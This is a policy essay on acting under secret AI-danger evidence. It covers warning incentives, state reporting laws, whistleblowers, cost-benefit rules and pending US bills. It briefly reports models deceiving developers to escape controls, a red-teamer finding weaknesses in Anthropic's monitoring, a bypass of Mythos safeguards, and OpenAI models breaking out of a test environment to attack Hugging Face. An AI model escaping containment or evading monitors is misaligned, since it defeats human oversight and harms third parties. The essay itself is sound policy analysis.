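A public warning also gives information to competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer with verifiable evidence that its AI system is dangerous. Publishing a warning lets defenders prepare, but a rival may infer that the developer is ahead and speed up its own research, which makes an accident more likely.

Some developers in the model are advanced, meaning they have a lead that the rival could still close. A developer gains *b* from issuing a warning and pays a cost to prepare it, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *C*. If the rival speeds up, the developer loses *K*, which is larger for advanced developers (*K_H*) than for others (*K_L*) because they have more to lose. When the rival speeds up after a fraction *x* of warnings, a developer issues one only if its cost is below *b* − *Kx*, so:

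*share of developers that warn = (b − K × x) / C*

The rival speeds up only if it thinks the chance that the sender is advanced is at least *u*. Suppose *K_L* is 1, *K_H* is 2, *C* is 6, *u* is 0.5 and the benefit of a warning, *b*, is 2. Suppose also that 60% of developers with dangerous findings are advanced (*q* = 0.6).

If the rival never sped up, a third of each group would issue warnings. Advanced developers would send 60% of them, which would give the rival a reason to speed up. If the rival always sped up, no advanced developer would issue a warning, and the rival would have no reason to respond. It therefore speeds up just often enough that advanced developers send exactly half of the warnings. Ding derives how often that is:

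*x = b / b†, where b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)*

Here *b†* = 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 / 0.1 = 4, so the rival speeds up after 50% of warnings. About 17% of advanced developers and 25% of the others issue a warning.

Suppose the government then rewards warnings, raising *b* to 3. The shares that issue warnings rise to 25% and 37.5%, but the rival now speeds up after 75% of them. There are 1.5 times as many warnings, and each is 1.5 times as likely to provoke the rival, so the rival speeds up 2.25 times as often. Advanced developers still send half of the warnings. Someone who checked only the number of warnings and who sent them would think the policy had worked.

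Warnings make people safer only if they prevent more risk than they add. In Ding's illustration, a public warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up in response raises it by 4. Warnings then help only if the rival speeds up after fewer than 75% of them, so the government's reward would cancel their entire benefit.

Now suppose developers can also warn defenders in confidence. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers the chance of an accident by only 2 points and is worth 2.75 to the developer instead of 3. By reporting in confidence, an advanced developer gives up 0.25 but avoids an expected loss of 2*x*, where *x* is the chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning. It is therefore indifferent between the two channels when *x* is 12.5%. If *x* were higher, every advanced developer would report in confidence and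 only the others would issue public warnings, so the rival would stop responding to public warnings.

The table applies the same numbers to both cases and to laws that force developers to report every dangerous finding.

| | Advanced developers that report | Others that report | Rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident risk per dangerous finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings only, *b* = 2 | 17% | 25% | 50% | −0.2 points |
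| Public warnings only, *b* = 3 | 25% | 37.5% | 75% | 0 |
| Choice of public (3) or confidential (2.75) | 46% | 48% | 12.5% | −1.1 points |
| Compulsory and public | 100% | 100% | 100% | +1 point |
| Compulsory and confidential | 100% | 100% | No public warnings | −2 points |

Compulsory confidential reporting does best here, but only if developers don't run fewer tests as a result. Compulsory publication does worst because it removes the rival's doubt about which developers chose to disclose.

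The result depends on several assumptions:

- The rival can still catch up. If the lead were out of reach, news of it would discourage the rival instead.
- Advanced developers lose more than others when the rival speeds up. Otherwise they would have no special reason to stay silent.
- Confidential reports never reach the rival. This is doubtful under the 2024 plan, which counts other AI companies among the defenders.
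- The warning reveals only the danger. In April Anthropic published test results alongside its warning, so OpenAI could learn directly how good the model was.

Ding also finds that, as the reward rises, the share of warnings that come from advanced developers stays exactly constant only if all rivals speed up at the same level of belief. If rivals speed up at different levels, the share rises with the reward, but by less than it would if they did not react.

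The model is an argument about incentives, and there is little evidence yet of how often rivals behave this way. Ding says it is impossible to tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. In the best example, OpenAI says it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This suggests that news of progress can prompt a rival to act quickly, but the rumours were not a safety warning.

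One result supports voluntary public warnings. If a developer's only reward for a warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt the developer too, it will warn only when that protection outweighs the risk from its rival. A forecaster can then take the warning as a sign that the developer expects it to do more good than harm. This inference is weaker if the developer also gains publicity or a subsidy.

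### What developers must report now

The 2024 plan would have built on an executive order that made developers report some test results to the US Commerce Department. The government has since rescinded the order, and Congress is still considering bills to regulate frontier AI. The main American reporting rules now come from two states.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same thresholds. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

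| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state office agrees to |
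| Who reads the reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What developers publish | Safety frameworks and reports on released models, with redactions | The same |
| Anonymised yearly summary of incidents | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Protection for staff | Specific rules for some employees | No section on whistleblowers |

Neither law requires a developer to report a dangerous capability as soon as it finds one. A critical safety incident generally involves actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. A developer that discovered its model could help build a biological weapon would have no incident to report. The state might learn of this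 from a quarterly summary, and the public from the report that accompanies the model's release.

If the developer never releases the model, as Anthropic plans with Model 2, no release report is due. The summaries of risk from internal use are confidential, and both states exempt them from their public records laws. California's final amendments removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements, according to a California Legislature analysis.

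The laws help outsiders somewhat in judging the evidence they do see. Developers must describe and justify each redaction, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Forecasters can therefore consider a false announcement slightly less likely than before. But the same amendments cut California's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large.

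State officials may pass reports on to other parts of government. Neither law sets up the working groups of defenders described in the 2024 plan, so a quarterly summary could stay with an office that cannot act on it.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to write model reports, which regulators read in private. Charnock and colleagues note that these reports must cover how a model helps to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The EU's AI Act separately requires a public summary of each model's training data. Bommasani and colleagues note that the Act also builds on existing EU rules for whistleblowers and lets people complain to the authorities about violations.

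Developers also share information with each other, though in 2024 O'Brien and colleagues found that they rarely exchanged test results because they feared leaking trade secrets and breaking competition law. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have since agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. The public doesn't see what they share, and the agreement is not a whistleblower scheme. Sharing makes sense for flaws that affect several companies' models. But sharing news of a capability informs the rivals from whom an advanced developer in Ding's model most wants to hide it, so forecasters should not assume that members tell each other everything.

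### Staff who speak up

Many of the people who could tell the government about a hidden danger have signed NDAs. In June 2024, current and former AI company employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that the companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about AI's risks, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Most whistleblower laws were little help, because they protect people who report lawbreaking. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a company can take a serious risk, or break its own safety policy, without breaking any law.

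SB 53 partly closes this gap. It bans contracts and policies that stop covered employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks, so an employee who sees the company ignore its framework may now have a violation to report. These companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who wins a retaliation lawsuit can recover legal fees.

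The protection is still narrow. It covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who comes across an alarming result may not qualify. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists.

The late amendments to SB 53 also removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. Developers often hire outside contractors to test for dangerous capabilities. These testers can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, as any member of the public can, but the bill would not protect them from a claim under an NDA.

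Forecasters may learn nothing from even a successful report, because California exempts employees' reports from its public records law. If an AI company's staff say nothing publicly, they may have no concerns, their contracts may stop them from speaking, or they may have already told the state.

### What to disclose about internal models

California's quarterly summaries could become the main official record of models that the public can't use, but SB 53 doesn't specify which facts they must contain. Charnock and colleagues list questions that developers could answer. Their questions cover any model that does sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or writing training data, even if customers can use it too. A rule limited to unreleased models would miss a public model that was helping to train its successor.

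Some of the questions are about how much freedom the models have, such as whether they usually work for seconds, minutes, hours or days without a person steering them, and what share of the changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews. The answers would help outsiders estimate how far a mistake could spread before anyone noticed it. Two developers with equally capable models run different risks if one lets its models work alone for days and has experts review 5% of changes, while the other lets them work alone for only minutes and has experts review everything.

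Charnock and colleagues would also ask developers about safeguards: which uses they forbid, who has access, how they respond to worrying behaviour and whether they have tried to get their models past their own monitoring. Knowing that monitoring exists isn't enough, because it may have undiscovered weaknesses. David Rein of METR found several when he spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems.

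Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish short summaries and give the details to regulators or to trusted outsiders under NDAs, because publishing full answers could help attackers, competitors or a misaligned model. For example, a developer could say publicly that its models write code and training data, but tell only the regulator which training systems the models can change.

This would suit the state laws, which already provide a confidential channel. But companies would choose what goes into the public summaries, so these would have the same biases as other selective releases unless every developer had to answer the same questions.

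## How should policymakers act before the evidence is public?

After estimating how likely a danger is, a policymaker still has to decide what to do about it. That decision also depends on how burdensome the precaution would be. An easy precaution can make sense even if the danger probably isn't real, and a danger that probably is real doesn't always justify a burdensome one.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

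Let *p* be the probability that the harm will happen if nobody acts, *L* the loss that a precaution would then prevent, and *C* the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worth taking when the expected saving exceeds the cost:

*p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L*

Suppose attackers with a new AI model might do $5 billion of damage, and a precaution would prevent all of it. If the precaution costs $200 million, it is justified when the probability of that damage is above 4%. If it costs $4 billion, the probability must be above 80%.

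Two ministers may hear the same warning from a developer, be unable to read the evidence, and put the probability of harm at 10% and 60%. They should still agree to buy the $200 million precaution and reject the $4 billion one. Their disagreement matters only for measures whose threshold falls between their estimates, such as one that costs $2 billion and is worth buying only if the probability of harm is above 40%.

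The threshold rises if a precaution works only partly. If the $200 million measure would prevent half of the damage, it is worth buying only if the probability of an attack is at least 8%. Precautions also overlap. If software makers have already prevented $3 billion of the damage, the $4 billion measure can save at most $2 billion and isn't worth buying even if the attack is certain.

The rule gives every dollar the same weight, so it is a poor guide to disasters that a country could not recover from. A government may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid such a disaster, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they get back on average.

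### When waiting pays

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. Which mistake is worse depends on what policymakers would learn by waiting and how much harm could happen in the meantime.

The minister sees a 60% chance of harm, and the precaution costs $2 billion. An outside test would report danger in 95% of cases where the harm is coming and in 10% of cases where it isn't. As in the earlier example of a developer's delayed test results, the minister should then raise the estimate to 93% if the test reports danger and lower it to 8% if it doesn't. The table gives the expected total of spending and damage, in billions of dollars, assuming the test is free.

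| | No damage during the wait | Half of the damage would come during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Act now | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Wait for the test, then decide | 1.37 | 2.80 |
| Buy temporary protection for $0.2 billion, then decide | 1.57 | 1.50 |

If no damage can occur before the test result arrives, the test saves $630 million on average, so the minister should be willing to pay up to that much for it. This advantage disappears if more than about 22% of the damage would occur before the result. A temporary precaution can then be the best choice, because it protects people during the test and commits the government to little.

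The same test would not help the minister decide on the $200 million precaution. Even a reassuring result would leave the probability at 8%, above the 4% threshold, so the minister would buy the precaution either way. Officials who ask for more evidence should be able to name a result that would change their decision.

When a warning is about software flaws, a bank that waits for proof until the embargo ends loses much of the benefit of preparing to install patches quickly. The published details would be more useful for a slower decision, such as whether to set up a permanent regulator.

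### What governments did about Mythos

Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #2* that in April 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, summoned Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting about cyber risk. Anthropic had said it was discussing with US officials what Claude Mythos Preview could do in attack and defence. So the government had heard the company's account, but this doesn't show that Bessent or Powell had seen any of the unpublished flaws.

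They could also draw on Anthropic's published tests. In one, the company tested its models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash each model caused on a five-level scale. The earlier models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached the third level once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten targets. Outsiders could not rerun this test in April. They also had reason to be wary of the source, since *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) counts warnings about dangerous models among the ways AI companies compete for attention and investment.

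The meeting was still a sensible decision. Suppose it and the work that followed cost $10 million, and better preparation would prevent 1% of a $5 billion loss. The meeting was then worth holding if the chance of that loss was above 20%, and a well-informed official in April could easily have put it higher. Mowshowitz thought Bessent and Powell had called in the wrong executives, which would reduce the share of the loss the meeting could prevent.

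On March 30, before Anthropic's announcement, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on a simulated attack on a company network. Woodward and Rogoyski write that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 per attempt. None had finished it. On April 15 the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned that AI would make attacks easier, faster and cheaper, and would at first expose organisations that had neglected basic security. The UK AI Security Institute also ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. Horne's advice was sound whether or not he had seen those results, because basic security would have been worth improving even if Anthropic had exaggerated.

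The US government took a much more disruptive step on June 12, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, even one working in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Reports suggested that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards, which would have let users find unknown flaws and write working exploits. Anthropic could not quickly separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Some businesses lost access in the middle of a task. On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule for Mythos, and on July 1 Fable became available abroad again with tighter safeguards.

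There was a case for acting fast. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic knew of patches for only 97 of the flaws its model had found, so a public model that could find and exploit the rest might have done great damage before any outside test was finished. The department also eased the order within weeks. But the case for speed has to be weighed against the harm of a worldwide shutdown, which was far greater than that of the licensing rule as written. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the department published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Outsiders therefore can't tell what probability of harm the officials had in mind, or whether they had foreseen the shutdown.

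The order also addressed only part of the risk. Limits on who may use a model would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term risk comes from how companies deploy and contain their models.

### Tobacco and Iraq

Governments have made serious mistakes in both directions when someone else held the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues give smoking as an example of a danger that companies knew about and played down. By the early 1950s independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. The companies responded by promoting doubt, which one executive called "our product." In 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. They also supported research organisations that called for more studies, which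 made the science look unsettled.

The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later, cigarette packs had to carry a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied against anything stronger, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. Lawsuits eventually exposed what the companies had known, and in 1998 the four largest settled with 52 states and territories for an estimated $200 billion or more over the first 25 years.

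Secrecy was only part of the problem, because the public studies already justified a stronger warning. A warning label costs very little, so it takes less evidence to justify. The call for more research was effective because waiting sounded reasonable. But the companies never said what result would satisfy them, and people kept dying in the meantime.

Iraq was the opposite case. In October 2002 a classified US intelligence estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Congress authorised war that month, and the invasion began in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the estimate's main judgements overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it.

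The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came largely from one informant, codenamed Curveball. German intelligence passed on his statements, but the CIA could not question him until 2004. One of the sources who seemed to corroborate him was a man the US Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled a fabricator. Some agencies also disagreed with parts of the estimate. The Department of Energy, for example, doubted that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were meant for enriching uranium. The public version left out many of the caveats and did not name the dissenting agencies.

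UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and were also testing the claims independently. On March 7, 2003, the head of the UN's nuclear agency reported no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and the chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, said the remaining work would take months. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Supporters of the war replied that Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so a failure to find weapons proved little. That was a fair reason to give the inspections less weight, but months of searching with access to suspected sites should still have lowered the estimated probability that Iraq had banned weapons.

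| | Tobacco | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the hidden evidence | Companies | Intelligence agencies |
| What the public heard | The danger was uncertain | The danger was nearly certain |
| What was missing | Outside access to company research | Visible dissent and a check on whether sources were independent |
| Independent evidence that got too little weight | Medical studies | UN inspections |

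Always acting on secret warnings would have failed in Iraq, and ignoring dangers until companies admitted them would have failed with tobacco. Both cases are famous because they went badly, so they do not show how often hidden evidence misleads. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives. Still, an AI developer could have reasons to overstate or understate a danger, depending on its audience.

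### How to check a decision based on secrets

Legislators and judges can examine secret evidence without publishing it, but access alone is a weak check. In 2002, members of Congress could read the full intelligence estimate on Iraq in a secure room before voting, and reportedly only a few did. A closed hearing works better if the committee's own experts have read the documents first and can question dissenting officials. For the June order, a committee could have asked who had reproduced the way around Anthropic's safeguards, and whether anyone had warned that the company could not sort its users by nationality.

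When evidence is secret, courts need someone who can see it and argue the other side. In some British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate reads the secret evidence and challenges it for the person affected, but generally can't discuss it with that person afterwards. The American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance can appoint outside lawyers and technical experts for a similar purpose. In a case about an AI model, a cleared engineer might be more useful than another lawyer, since the judge would need to know whether the model was tested properly.

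Secret evidence is also easier to accept if the rule for using it is public. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, October 2026) noted that the Trump administration had not published its framework for reviewing AI models, which Conner calls a de facto licensing system. It was unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it. A government could announce that it will restrict any model that passes a certain danger level, while keeping the test questions and results secret. If the rule is secret too, a court has little to compare the decision with.

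Publishing the evidence later lets people judge officials by what they knew at the time. This works best when officials have to write down, on the day they decide, how likely they think the harm is, how large the loss would be and what the measure would cost. They could publish a hash of that document immediately so that people can later check that it wasn't changed.

Such a record would also protect officials who made a good decision that turned out to be unnecessary. Suppose a government takes 50 separate precautions, each costing $200 million, against dangers that each have a 10% chance of causing a preventable $5 billion loss. It spends $10 billion and prevents $25 billion of damage on average, even though about 45 of the 50 precautions will look like false alarms.

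Expiry clauses force officials to decide again when they know more. The 2002 authorisation for war in Iraq had no such clause and remained in force for more than twenty years. A restriction based on embargoed evidence should expire shortly after that evidence is due. If a developer has promised details within 90 days, a restriction that lapses on day 60 will make officials repeat the same debate, while one that lapses on day 120 allows for some delay. Officials who want to renew the restriction should have to explain what the new evidence showed, or why it was not released.

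### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three substantial proposals for regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who would see the evidence and how much the government could demand.

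| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| Stage | Discussion draft | Introduced December 3 | Revised version of a July bill |
| Who evaluates models | Government staff inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main requirement | Meet government safety standards | Get approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

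The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills. Government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release, so they would see models that the public may never use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set limits. The bill is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, though only one sponsor is a Republican.

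The MONITOR Act, announced in a release that Targeted News Service carried, would create a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

The FRONTIER Act would rely more on disclosure. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) describes the July version, under which large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and help enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, adds that developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and that three of the four kinds of incident would not require actual harm. That would cover more than California's law, which mostly requires harm. The post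 objects that the government would receive a lot of information but could act only on large events.

Supporters of such laws argue that companies can limit voluntary access however they want. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations made this argument in a September letter to the Senate, asking for mandatory, independent evaluations and safety standards set by the government. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, Jacobs argued that companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. Under the evaluators' current agreements, developers can still refuse requests and remove confidential findings from reports, which supports the argument about access.

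The most serious practical objection is that good tests may not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this objection in June to a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, because the framework's audits and risk evaluations depended on methods that nobody had developed. The objection applies to these bills too. A regulator that must decide whether to approve every model, but has only weak tests, will either block harmless models or approve dangerous ones.

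The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues instead that the government should license private verifiers, because the tests still have to be invented. Under the June draft it defends, if a verifier found a model too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general would have to ask a court to block it. This would give the developer a chance to challenge the evidence but could take time. Private verifiers might also be too lenient with the companies they check. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent.

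Weak tests are a better reason to deny the government the power to block models than to deny it the power to inspect them. Letting an official read internal test results and incident reports takes some of a developer's time and creates some risk of leaks, while blocking a model can cost the developer billions of dollars. Inspection can therefore be justified on much weaker evidence, and it would help the government develop better tests. The public might not learn much more, though, because the July FRONTIER text allows developers to redact their published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, among other things.

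The power to block models could also be misused or used clumsily. Many foreign users have already lost access to a model overnight, and France's president warned after the June order that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off. A permanent licensing system would put such decisions through a more regular process, but the evidence behind them would be no easier for allies to check. Jacobs's office promises due process and calls the SAFE AI Act's emergency power "targeted", but the risk of misuse or clumsy use depends largely on how the final text limits that power.

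Earlier proposals would have overridden state laws. Roll Call described one in June (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and Stan reported another in September (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A single national rule would be simpler for companies to follow, but weak federal rules on tobacco blocked stronger state measures. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws on AI.

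Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, without waiting for Congress. The researchers consider delay the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary, however, would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. If the provisions for government evaluators are among those delayed, then for the first 18 months the Secretary could have to decide whether to use those powers based on evidence that developers chose to share.
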